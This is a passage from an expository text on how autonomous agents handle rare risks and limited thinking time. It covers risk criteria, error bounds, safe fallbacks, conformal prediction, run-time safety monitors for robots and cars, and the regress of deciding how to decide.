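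*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits on a probability can lead to bad decisions, and recommends using all the available information about it instead. For example, suppose an old operation kills 0.5% of patients, and a new one has killed none of its first 300. A hospital that compares 0.5% with the new operation's upper limit of 1% will keep the old one. But if all death rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the new operation's expected death rate is now about 0.33%, so keeping the old one would probably lead to more deaths. That estimate depends on the starting assumption, which can matter a great deal when there have been no failures.

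### Expected value, worst cases and tail risk

Suppose an agent has somehow learned the probability of every outcome. It still needs a rule for weighing a rare disaster against ordinary gains. Consider again the risky action A that failed the risk standard, its alternative B, and a new action C:

- A gains 40 with probability 99% and loses 2,000 with probability 1%.
- B gains 4 for certain.
- C gains 10, except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000.

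Three common criteria each choose a different action:

| Action | Expected value | Worst outcome | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **19.6** | −2,000 | −368 |
| B | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| C | 9.99 | −10,000 | **9.8** |

*Expected value*, which takes account of how likely and how bad every outcome is, favours A. An agent that follows it will almost certainly come out ahead over many independent decisions with affordable losses. But if a single loss of 2,000 would bankrupt the agent, it may never collect the average. Including the cost of bankruptcy in the utilities can fix this. If the loss counts as 10,000 instead of 2,000, A's expected value falls to about −60. The probabilities must still be right. If C's disaster happened once in a thousand times, C would be worse than B, but an agent that had drawn a few hundred representative samples would probably not notice.

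The *worst-case* criterion, also called *maximin*, compares actions by their worst possible outcomes and favours B. It requires no probabilities, so an agent can use it without a sound basis for estimating them. It also suits contests in which an opponent will find and exploit any weakness. But it would reject C even if the probability of disaster were one in a trillion. It also often fails to separate the options, because almost any real action, including crossing the road or staying at home, could conceivably end in death. Finally, the agent has to know the worst possible outcome, and the worst one a sampling agent has considered may not be the worst possible.

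*Tail-risk* criteria lie between these two. The one in the table is *conditional value at risk*, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. For A, the worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of losing 2,000 and a 4% chance of gaining 40, so the average is (0.01 × −2,000 + 0.04 × 40)/0.05 = −368. Large gains outside the worst 5% do not change this average, and a slight chance of disaster does not automatically rule an action out. A simpler measure, *value at risk*, is the result at the boundary of the worst 5%. For A this is a gain of 40, which does not reflect the possible loss of 2,000.

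The weakness of conditional value at risk is that someone has to choose the share. At 100% it equals expected value, and it approaches the worst case as the share shrinks towards zero. At 5%, C's disaster barely affects the average. At one in a million, C scores −10,000 and B ranks highest. A small share also requires many samples. Out of 100 representative samples, only five fall in the worst 5%, and the agent would need millions to learn anything about the worst millionth.

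An agent can also apply the risk standard first and then take the action with the highest expected value among those that pass. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000 or more, C is the best action left. If the agent does not know C's failure rate, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that C meets the limit. If the limit were one in a million, it would need three million such trials, and it could use B until it had them.

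## Error bounds, abstention and safe fallbacks

An agent can decide whether to take a risk without knowing the exact chance of disaster, as long as it has an upper bound on that chance and a fallback action to compare with. Suppose an action gains *g* if it goes well and loses *L* in a disaster, which has probability *p*. The fallback is worth *f*. The expected utility of acting is (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L*, which is at least *f* when

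*p* ≤ (*g* − *f*)/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1, *L* = 1,000 and *f* = 0, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about one in a thousand. If the agent can show that *p* is at most *u*, and *u* is no higher than the threshold, acting is at least as good as the fallback for every *p* the bound allows. If *u* is above the threshold, acting may still be better, but the agent has not shown that it is, so under the risk standard it takes the fallback or looks for a tighter bound.

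The threshold also depends heavily on how good the fallback is. With the same gain and loss as before:

| Value of the fallback | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| −10 | 1.1% |
| −100 | 10% |

Spacecraft engineers have long relied on a fallback that Mobility Engineering's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) calls "safe mode", in which a faulty craft does itself as little damage as possible while scientists on the ground work out what is wrong. An agent with such a fallback can be strict about how much risk it accepts, whereas a pilot whose only alternative is to ditch in the sea has to tolerate much more.

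Most bounds also have some chance of being wrong. If a risk bound of 0.05% has a 1% chance of being wrong, and disaster could be certain when it is wrong, the total risk could be as high as 0.99 × 0.05% + 1%, or about 1.05%. That is ten times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the bound is wrong. The calculation follows Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments.

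### Plans with upper and lower bounds

Some planners, such as *bounded real-time dynamic programming*, calculate bounds as they plan. This is an anytime algorithm for reaching a goal under uncertainty. For each state the agent might be in, it stores an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of reaching the goal from there by the best plan. It repeatedly simulates a journey to the goal and revises both estimates for the states along the way. When interrupted, it returns the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, explains that the expected cost of the resulting plan never exceeds the current pessimistic estimate if the planner starts from a pessimistic estimate that further planning can only lower.

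The agent can use these bounds to work out the most it could still gain by planning. If the optimistic estimate is 8 and the pessimistic one is 12, the current plan costs at most 12 on average and no plan costs less than 8, so further planning can save at most 4. Once the gap is smaller than the cost of the planning needed to close it, the plan meets the cost standard and the agent can stop.

The same estimates can also put an upper bound on the chance of a disaster. If a crash costs 10,000 and no other event has a negative cost, an expected cost of at most 12 means that the chance of a crash is at most 12/10,000, or 0.12%. That bound is slightly above a safety limit of one in a thousand. If more planning brings the pessimistic estimate down to 9, the chance is at most 0.09% and the agent can act. These bounds assume that the planner's model is correct. If its map omits a cliff, the bound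 can be low even for a route that goes over the edge.

Lin used the bounds to estimate the value of planning further, assuming that another round of planning would lower each pessimistic estimate by no more than the last round had. In one test, the agent moved through a simulated 100-by-100 grid with changeable winds and stayed in place while it planned. The method beat every fixed schedule of planning and acting, including the best-tuned ones. The agent's initial plan cost about ten times as much as the best one, so planning had a lot of room to improve it.

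### Learners that say "I don't know"

An agent may have to learn how its world works before it can plan. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". The chance that any answer in the whole run is further than a set distance from the truth must be below a set limit. After each "I don't know", the learner sees the correct answer, sometimes with random noise. It can abstain only a limited number of times. The guarantee holds for questions in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, so future questions need not resemble past ones.

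The simplest learner of this kind keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the evidence and answers only when they all give the same prediction. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one troublemaker, who starts a fight on any evening when a certain peacemaker is absent. The owner wants to predict fights but does not know who either person is. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. Whenever the remaining pairs lead to different predictions for an evening, the owner says "I don't know", and the outcome then rules out at least one pair, so the owner abstains at most 89 times. An owner who only memorized what happened with each group of customers might have to abstain 1,024 times.

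Many standard methods would guess instead. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly takes one route across a network and uses regression to estimate the cost of the others. The regression fits the data perfectly but estimates that an untried route costs 14, when it really costs 12. The familiar route costs 13, so the agent never tries the better one. A learner that knows what it knows would recognize that the data don't fully determine the untried route's cost, and would try it to find out. If the unknown route might lead to disaster, the agent should avoid it until it can learn the cost some other way.

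Some learners improve by seeing the correct answer after they abstain. This makes them harder to use for safety, because an agent that takes a fallback does not see what the risky action would have done. It has to learn that from a simulator, an expert or someone else's experience.

Noise increases the number of observations needed to learn the answers. Li and colleagues' learner needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations to estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error. For an ε of 0.1 percentage points and a δ of 5%, that is about 1.8 million observations, about 600 times as many as the rule of three requires when no trial fails.

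The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. If fights in the bar depend on a football result, the owner may rule out all but one pair and then make confident but wrong predictions. An evening that contradicts the last pair would reveal the problem, but it might come too late.

On some problems, a learner that may never be wrong has to abstain so often that it is useless. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner must find out which of *n* possible conditions matter. Li and colleagues report that the number of abstentions can grow like 2^(*n*/2), which is about a million for 40 conditions. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can label an action unsafe whenever it is uncertain, and with 40 conditions it will be wrong at most 41 times. It errs only by rejecting safe actions, because it labels an action safe only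 when every condition that might matter holds. If an agent can tolerate missed opportunities, and someone tells it afterwards which ones it missed, it does much better with this learner than with one that may never be wrong in either direction.

### Safety margins from past cases

*Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a delivery drone predicts how much battery power each flight will use. It calculates how far each of 1,000 past flights exceeded its prediction and keeps a reserve equal to the largest excess. If the next flight comes from the same mix as the others, each of the 1,001 flights is equally likely to have the largest excess. The chance that the next flight needs more than the reserve is therefore at most 1 in 1,001, which is the threshold from the start of this section. This bound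 holds however crude the predictor is, but a crude predictor will need a large reserve, which shortens the drone's range.

That figure is an average over the possible outcomes of the first 1,000 flights. Some drones will happen to record only easy flights and will set their reserves too low. In the worst case, about 37% of drones will have a true risk above the threshold, and they will carry the same inadequate reserve on every later flight. Limiting that share to 5% takes about 3,000 recorded flights, the same number the rule of three gives.

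*Conformal risk control* applies the same reasoning to any setting that makes an agent more or less cautious. Suppose an agent scores each proposed action for danger from 0 to 1 and acts only if the score is below a cutoff. It has records of 4,999 cases in which it knows what acting would have led to. For each cutoff, it counts the disasters it would have caused, adds one to allow for the next case, and divides by 5,000:

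| Cutoff | Share of cases in which it acts | Disasters in the records | (Disasters + 1)/5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 0 | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 3 | 0.08% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 9 | 0.20% |

The agent chooses the highest cutoff whose result is within its limit, so with a limit of 0.1% it chooses 0.2. As long as the next case comes from the same source as the records, the chance that the agent acts *and* causes a disaster is at most 0.1%.

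This guarantee covers all cases, including those in which the agent declines to act. Since it acts in 65% of cases, the risk per action could be 0.1%/0.65, or about 0.15%, which exceeds the threshold. With a limit of 0.04%, the agent would choose the cutoff of 0.1. Its risk per action would then be at most about 0.1%, but it would decline to act in 60% of cases.

An acceptable average risk can also hide a group of dangerous actions. If a tenth of the agent's actions take place at night and have a 0.5% chance of disaster, while the rest have a 0.04% chance, the average is below 0.09%. That is within a limit of 0.1%, but every action at night carries five times the permitted risk.

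Conformal methods don't require a list of hypotheses, but they assume that future data will resemble past data, which an agent often cannot check. A drone that set its battery reserve using data from a thousand summer flights has no guarantee in winter, when cold weakens the battery.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers may have no usable error bound for a complex controller, such as one that contains a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how it works inside. *Run-time assurance* reduces how much they have to understand. The complex controller operates the system until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple, verified controller takes over.

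*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies this to an autopilot that would be too expensive to verify directly. They note that a recovery controller is designed to be safe but will very probably disrupt the flight's purpose, so the monitor has to balance safety against efficiency. They set out to design the monitor with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

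The monitor must act while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, and its brakes take half a second to engage and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 3 metres to stop: 1 metre before the brakes engage and 2 metres while braking. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to intervene when an obstacle is 3.2 metres ahead. The monitor lets the complex controller continue only if the robot will still be able to stop at the next check, so the fallback is always available. The robot can then avoid every stationary obstacle that the monitor detects, however bad the complex controller's decisions are.

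But the proof holds only for a dry floor. If spilled water makes the brakes half as effective, the robot needs 5 metres to stop. If the monitor still waits until 3.2 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026) examines a warehouse with up to 40 robots in a zone, where the initial design has several similar weaknesses. The robots cannot detect unfamiliar inputs, such as unusual lighting, or gradual changes in conditions, and nothing guarantees that safety-critical commands reach them. The paper uses these weaknesses to work out what a run-time supervisor must do.

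If the monitor intervened at 5.2 metres everywhere, robots in a busy warehouse would stop constantly. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* recommends adjusting the safety controls to the situation, because risk depends on how exposed people are, how severe the harm would be and how controllable the situation is. A robot alone in an aisle can safely go faster than one beside a worker, as long as it can detect whether a worker is nearby.

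### Handing over to a specialist or a person

A safe fallback can do something other than stop. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, describes a self-driving car that switches between programs when something unexpected blocks its way. Its main program plans a route assuming there are no obstacles. A metareasoning program tracks how likely it is that the car faces no obstacle, a static one such as a parked car, one that stops and goes such as a garbage truck, or an erratic one such as an animal. This program can let the car continue, have it wait or edge forward to learn more, run a program made for one kind of obstacle, or hand control to the driver. A single model of the whole problem would have over a million states, even with only 30 intersections and three kinds of obstacle.

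The simulated route had 12 obstacles, three of each known kind and three that the car could not recognize. An obstacle counted as an "incident" if it would lead to a collision or an endless wait.

| Help available to the car | Incidents | Time driving itself | Handovers | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750 s |
| Driver and static-obstacle program | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700 s |
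| Driver, static and stop-and-go programs | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 650 s |
| Driver and all three programs | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 600 s |

The driver alone was enough to eliminate incidents, because the design assumes that the driver can handle anything. The added programs made the car faster and more independent. Svegliato and colleagues also proved that the car can get past every obstacle it can detect and identify, provided that it can always avoid a collision by stopping. The team then demonstrated the full system on a real road with a parked car, a slow car and an unpredictable pedestrian.

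*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with several levels of autonomy, each with its own restrictions and form of human help. The system learns from people's responses which level suits it. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines such a system so that it minimizes expected cost but never acts at a level that its current permissions rule out for that action in that state, no matter how much time it expects to save. This limit works only if the permissions are well chosen, though, and a system that may do too little by itself will keep interrupting people.

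An agent that could judge its competence before starting would know when to refuse a task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a machine's confidence in itself into five factors:

- whether the likely outcomes meet a standard that a human evaluator has set
- how good its planning algorithm is for the task
- how well its model and data fit the world
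- whether its objective matches what the user wants
- how it has performed in the past

They developed ways to calculate the first two, using simulated behaviour and models that predict performance, and illustrated them with a simulated delivery robot in a hostile environment. The robot can compare its expected outcomes with the evaluator's standard and report how far above or below that standard it is likely to perform.

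Israelsen and colleagues say the other three factors raise fundamental difficulties. The third would be the most useful for catching omissions such as the missing cliff. A robot with a wrong map might simulate 1,000 deliveries, succeed in 990 and report high confidence.

### When the fallback fails

Some machines cannot stop safely. *safety thinking* (2022) points out that a hovering drone or a standing legged robot crashes if it loses power. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but dangerous for others. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* counts blocking a fire truck as a safety incident even when nobody is hurt.

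Other fallbacks take too long. In Svegliato and colleagues' tests, handing control to the driver and back took 8 seconds. If the driver takes over halfway through that time, a car at 50 kilometres per hour has already travelled about 55 metres. Language models that reason before they answer can cause a similar delay. *MortalMATH* (2026) tested how models respond to a maths problem from someone in an emergency, such as a person whose parachute has failed. Reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, so even a safety warning at the end of the solution could come too late.

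A fallback can also disappear while the agent thinks. Suppose a drone is 30 metres from a power line, and the wind carries it 2 metres closer every second. If it needs 10 metres to turn away, it has 10 seconds to plan before it loses that option. During this time the value of its fallback may fall from 0 to −100, which raises the acceptable chance of disaster from 0.1% to 10%. The drone might then be right to try a manoeuvre that it was right to reject ten seconds earlier, even though the manoeuvre is no safer, because the alternative has become much worse.

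Lin tested the bound-based method in two simulated worlds where the wind moved the agent while it planned. In the first, winds almost everywhere blew the agent away from the goal. The method did well in many runs, but occasionally the agent drifted into a square it had never examined. It had no earlier bounds for predicting the value of planning there, so it paused to plan and drifted further. Planning only at the start, for one to three steps, was close to optimal. In the second world, Lin added a row of winds along the northern edge that gave a lost agent a way back, and the method did much better.

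Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, trained a metalevel policy to choose where to plan as well as when. In one test, a simulated robot crossed a radioactive area, receiving radiation both while moving and while planning. After training on 10,000 maps, it faced 1,000 new ones. They measured each method's radiation exposure above that of a perfect plan that took no time to compute. This excess was 2.4 times as large for Lin's method as for theirs, and 2.9 times as large for a learned policy that could plan only at the start. In one run, their robot planned briefly, moved to a square with little radiation and planned for longer there. It paused only once more in a journey of about 80 steps.

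The robot had an accurate model of its surroundings, and its training maps were of the same kind as the test maps. It also could not choose to go somewhere safe to plan, because the metalevel policy chooses only between planning and following the planner's current route. If that route never passes through a safe square, the robot never gets to plan in one.

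## Deciding how to decide, and what that costs

The robot that crossed the radioactive area had a metalevel policy for deciding when it had planned enough, but it could not judge whether that policy was good. Its designers had dealt with that beforehand by training the policy on 10,000 maps. An agent that has to judge its own policy faces a regress, because judging whether its reasoning is adequate takes more reasoning, which may also be inadequate.

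Thorstad illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At the lowest level, she chooses between sums of money. But she can also choose how to work out the sum, perhaps with a rule of thumb or a spreadsheet, and that is a second decision problem. Deciding how to choose between the rule of thumb and the spreadsheet is a third. If she had to solve each problem before the one below it, she would never save anything.

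The regress is also a problem for theorists. If an agent chooses actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that it chooses its decision methods perfectly.

### Following the regress past infinity

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, set out to show that the theorists' assumption can be consistent. In his example, an agent can take $100 for certain or choose an option that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it doesn't know what the second option pays until it does the calculation. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both answers as possible, although one of them is logically impossible.

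Besides picking an option, the agent can now try to test the number, but it may be unsure whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but it may be unsure which book to buy. Lipman looked for a complete set of options, one that already contains every available way to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set.

The original actions are level 0, the ways of deliberating about them are level 1, the ways of deliberating about those are level 2, and so on. The finite levels don't always include every way of deliberating. For example, a procedure could run one computation about the uncertainties at level 0, then one about those at level 1, and continue upwards without end. This procedure reduces the agent's uncertainty, but it doesn't belong to any finite level because it draws on all of them. The theorist therefore has to add a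 level above all the finite ones, then another above that, which mathematicians call *transfinite* counting. Lipman proved that if the sequence goes on long enough, new options stop appearing.

The proof requires a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, though that limit may be infinite. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and concerns a limited number of levels, and if every procedure has some maximum number of steps. These conditions are closer to those of a real computer.

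Lipman argues that once the set of options is complete, it is consistent to assume that the agent takes whichever option it perceives as best, because thinking further is one of the options. The theorist, not the agent, works through the levels to describe the agent's situation fully.

This answers the charge of inconsistency but does not reassure the agent. Lipman's proof shows that a complete set exists without showing how to construct it, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. If the agent is wrongly convinced that the number is not prime, it will choose the second option and get nothing, and its choice will still count as optimal in the model. Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, so the agent can never remove all its doubts.

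Thorstad objects that such hierarchies have little to do with the problems limited agents face. The effort needed to solve each level's problem rises rapidly, while the benefit of going up another level soon shrinks.

### Stopping after a few levels

In daily life people do stop the regress, and Hanti Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asked what makes stopping rational. He answers that an agent may stop once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer clearly better than one of the available actions. The saver can use her rule of thumb as soon as she sees no clear advantage in comparing methods further.

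A limited agent could meet this condition, since it does not require an exact value for every possible line of thought. But the agent can apply it only to advantages it can see. If the saver has never heard of inflation, she may see no advantage in looking for a better method, though ten more minutes of looking might have changed her plan completely.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed another way to stop the regress, in which the agent at some level just takes a satisfactory option. Thorstad replies that such an agent still needs an aspiration level, a rule for adjusting that level, and an order in which to examine the options. The agent can deliberate about all of these, so the regress continues.

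Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. He connects the regress with a paradox he calls *rational irrationality*, in which sensible ways of thinking lead to actions that look irrational. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Many later theorists avoid the paradox by calling an action rational whenever it results from rational deliberation.

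Thorstad tests that view on a well-known question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. They may still have a good policy for when to check quick answers. Suppose quick answers are wrong 2% of the time, a wrong answer loses 10 points, and a check loses 1 point but catches every error. Checking would save only 0.2 points on average, less than the 1 point it loses, so the person should not check, even though 2% of the answers will be wrong.

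Thorstad holds that the policy is rational but that those wrong answers, and the hasty reasoning behind them, are not. He rejects the view that the answers count as rational because a rational policy let them through. This seems right, since a person who learns of the mistake will correct the answer without necessarily changing the policy. The distinction also matters for safety. If a wrong answer costs 10,000, a check is worth up to 200, and showing that the old policy was reasonable for small purchases does not show that it is adequate here.

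Thorstad does not think an agent needs to solve all the levels together. It faces a decision problem only at levels where it can act, which for people probably means the first few. Even at those levels, it need not reason explicitly. Some researchers believe people control their thinking largely through feelings that arise as they think, such as doubt. Monitoring one's thinking this way takes little effort, but the feelings may not be accurate.

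Bounded optimality stops the regress inside the agent by requiring a justification only for the program, but the designer who chooses the program also has limited time and knowledge. Still, the designer can spend months on a choice that the agent would have to make in a second, and can use the result millions of times.

### Three problems that are hard to solve exactly

Choosing computations perfectly can be very hard for an agent, even without going up another level to reason about how to choose them. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved that three simplified versions of the task are *NP-hard*. If an algorithm could solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, similarly fast algorithms would exist for thousands of other problems, including the travelling salesman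 problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The first problem is how to divide computing time among several tasks. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It can improve each city's routes with an anytime algorithm, and it knows exactly how much any amount of computing will save. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5, by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. If it had a sixth hour, it should change the whole allocation and give all six hours to the third city, which would save 4.

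This problem is easy if every task has diminishing returns, because the company can keep giving the next bit of time to whichever city will gain the most. Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often don't have diminishing returns. Many have a set-up phase that brings no improvement, and a route planner that has stopped finding better routes may start finding them again when it switches to a different kind of change.

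In the second problem, the agent must choose which options to evaluate. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at one of three sites, or not dig, which is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 and has a probability of 1/8. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, each with a probability of 1/2. The robot has 5 units of time for tests. The silver test takes 3 units and the other two take 2 each. The silver and copper tests are always right, but the gold test is wrong one time in fifteen.

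The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should use the remaining time to test for gold. Otherwise, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best one that starts with gold. With three sites the robot can compare every plan, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of sites. Choosing the first test is NP-hard even if each option needs at most one test and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

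In the third problem, the agent must choose which questions to ask about its situation. A robot comes to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Either of the first two actions destroys the robot if it has misidentified the gap, so it must be certain before it tries them. It can run three tests:

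| Test | If yes, the gap could be | If no, the gap could be |
|---|---|---|
| Am I inside a building? | Staircase | Any of the three |
| Can I hear a dropped object land? | Staircase or hole | Hole or canyon |
| Can I walk around the gap? | Staircase or hole | Any of the three |

When a gap is consistent with both answers to a test, each answer is equally likely. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because no other test can identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two tests, it should first drop an object and listen. If it hears a sound, it should then check whether it is indoors. If it hears nothing, it should check whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests is worth at most 1/3. A robot that looked only one test ahead would see no value in dropping the object.

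Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard even when the type of gap determines every answer. In general it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more.

All these results concern exact solutions and the hardest cases. An agent may still find the best computation quickly in most cases, or a nearly best one in all of them. Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not mean their results as an argument against metareasoning, and they suggest developing algorithms for meta-metareasoning, among other research.

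### Why "only polynomially harder" can still be too hard

Christopher Lin, whose planner with upper and lower cost bounds appeared in the previous section, proved a theorem that sounds much more encouraging. It applies to *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of planning in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities. At each step, the agent either lets its planner run a little longer or takes the action the planner currently recommends. The theorem shows that if the planner takes *T* steps to solve the original problem, finding the best policy for this choice (optimal metareasoning) takes time at most polynomial in *T*, that is, at most some fixed power of *T*.

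To prove this, Lin treats the metareasoning problem as a larger planning problem, in which each state combines the agent's position in the world with the planner's internal state. If a map has 10,000 squares and the planner passes through a million internal states before it finishes, the larger problem has up to 10 billion states. A computer can solve such a problem in time polynomial in its size, but 10 billion states is a lot to consider when deciding whether to think for another second.

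Lin's theorem is consistent with the hardness results because it measures difficulty against a different baseline. Conitzer and Sandholm measure it against the length of a compact description, such as a list of sites and tests. A list of 40 sites is short, but each site may be untested, tested positive or tested negative, so the robot has 3^40 possible states of knowledge, or about 12 billion billion. Lin compares metareasoning with a planner's whole run over a problem that lists every state explicitly. If the planner needs exponential time, metareasoning may too, and the theorem still holds. Lin's agent also has less to decide, since it chooses only whether to run its one planner rather than which of many computations to run.

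Lin concluded that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical", for three reasons:

- It takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem, so the agent must decide how much time to give it, and the regress begins again.
- The construction in the proof runs the planner to the end, so the agent might have to solve the original problem completely before it could work out whether solving it was worthwhile.
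- The agent must know in advance how the planner will behave at every step. Without this knowledge it would have to learn it, which is harder still.

His bound-based method avoids these difficulties by treating each decision to think as if it were the last.

### Dividing time between preparation and execution

Even approximate metareasoning uses time that the agent could spend on the problem itself. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), Horvitz and John Breese called dividing time between the two the *metareasoning-partition problem*. Suppose an agent can reorganize a problem before solving it, and that after *t* seconds of preparation the solution takes 100/(1 + *t*) seconds. Without preparation, the agent needs 100 seconds. With 9 seconds of preparation it needs 10 more, for a total of 19, and with 24 it needs 4 more, for a total of 28. The best choice is 9 seconds,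 because each further second of preparation saves less than a second of solving.

In practice, the agent rarely knows exactly how much time preparation will save. *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (Breese and Horvitz, 1990) showed that the right amount of preparation then depends on how harm increases with delay. Suppose an agent can prepare for 5 seconds and then solve the problem in 10, or prepare for 8 seconds and then solve it in either 1 or 9, with equal probability. The longer preparation gives an average total of 13 seconds instead of 15, so it is better if every second of delay does the same harm. But if the answer is worthless after 16 seconds, the shorter preparation always succeeds and the longer one fails half the time. With a hard deadline, the agent should maximize its chance of finishing in time and ignore the average total time.

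Breese and Horvitz applied this to networks of linked probabilities, like the one in the intensive-care example. A program can calculate much faster if it first groups the variables well, but finding the best grouping is NP-hard too. Their program therefore used an anytime search for good groupings, and after each short stretch of searching it compared the expected value of stopping with that of searching a little longer. It based the comparison on statistics they had collected beforehand by running the search on many random networks.

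They warned that the overhead of such comparisons could outweigh the benefit. In the example with 100/(1 + *t*), suppose the agent stops to reconsider after every second of preparation, and each comparison takes half a second. Even if it allows for this and stops at the best moment, after 7 seconds of preparation, it needs 7 + 3.5 + 12.5 = 23 seconds. An agent that never reconsidered and always prepared for a fixed time would do better with any whole number of seconds from 5 to 17. The range is this wide because the total time changes slowly near its minimum.

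A crude rule would do worse if problems varied greatly. If some needed no preparation and others needed an hour, no fixed time would suit them all, and spending half a second telling them apart could save far more time than that. Whether metareasoning is worthwhile therefore depends on how much problems differ and how quickly the agent can detect the difference. Horvitz and Breese treated the effort of working out the division as constant, so the calculation doesn't need another level above it. This assumption is reasonable when the effort is small and predictable.

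### Rules too fast to justify

An essay on an online forum for AI alignment research illustrates the regress with a parable. An agent takes time off from acting to look for a faster way of making decisions, and finds one. It then builds a procedure for deciding when to look for such improvements, and another procedure for improving the first. It keeps adding levels until a "dumb and fast predator" eats it. The essay calls the part of an agent's thinking that it has never examined its *boundary*. Every agent has one because its resources run out, and any justification the agent gives for its choices eventually relies on something within that boundary.

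In the discussion that followed, the essay's author added that the problem is worst for fast decisions. Suppose an agent applies a heuristic 100 times a second, and justifying a single use takes 10 seconds. Each second of activity then requires 1,000 seconds of justification, so the agent falls further behind the longer it acts. The agent could not show that its decisions were sound, though a more powerful agent might be able to.

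Several commenters suggested ways to avoid the regress. One proposed that the agent use a single decision procedure for everything, including improving the procedure itself. The author answered that any procedure sophisticated enough to work in general must make many small internal choices, and cannot run in full for each one. Another commenter observed that people who tune machine-learning systems face the same regress and stop after a level or two, because further levels bring little improvement and take much more computation. That commenter conceded that the belief in diminishing returns comes from experience and has no proof. A third suggested building the agent around a small fixed core that learns how to use a larger computer, with a mathematical guarantee on how far the core's performance can fall short.

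The author wanted a theory that could be condensed into rules that can be applied as fast as the decisions they govern. For a heuristic that the agent uses repeatedly, a less ambitious approach is to justify it once instead of at every use. At 10 seconds per case, checking 3,000 cases takes a little over eight hours. If the heuristic fails in none of them, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate, however often the agent uses it afterwards. But this justification holds only while new cases resemble those checked, and noticing when they no longer do takes more reasoning.

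### Trusting one's own reasoning in the long run

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) proves that a limited reasoner can have a certain kind of well-founded trust in itself. The paper deals with uncertainty about mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. Its reasoner works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Each day, a slow but reliable process proves a few more statements, and the prices change.

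The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from the market while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose the market offers shares in a series of remote digits of π, each paying $1 if its digit is a 7, and always prices them at 15 cents. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader could make unlimited profits by continuing to sell them. The prices must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless some efficient strategy can detect a pattern in the digits. This gives Savage's bettor a sensible probability for a digit without having to calculate the digit.

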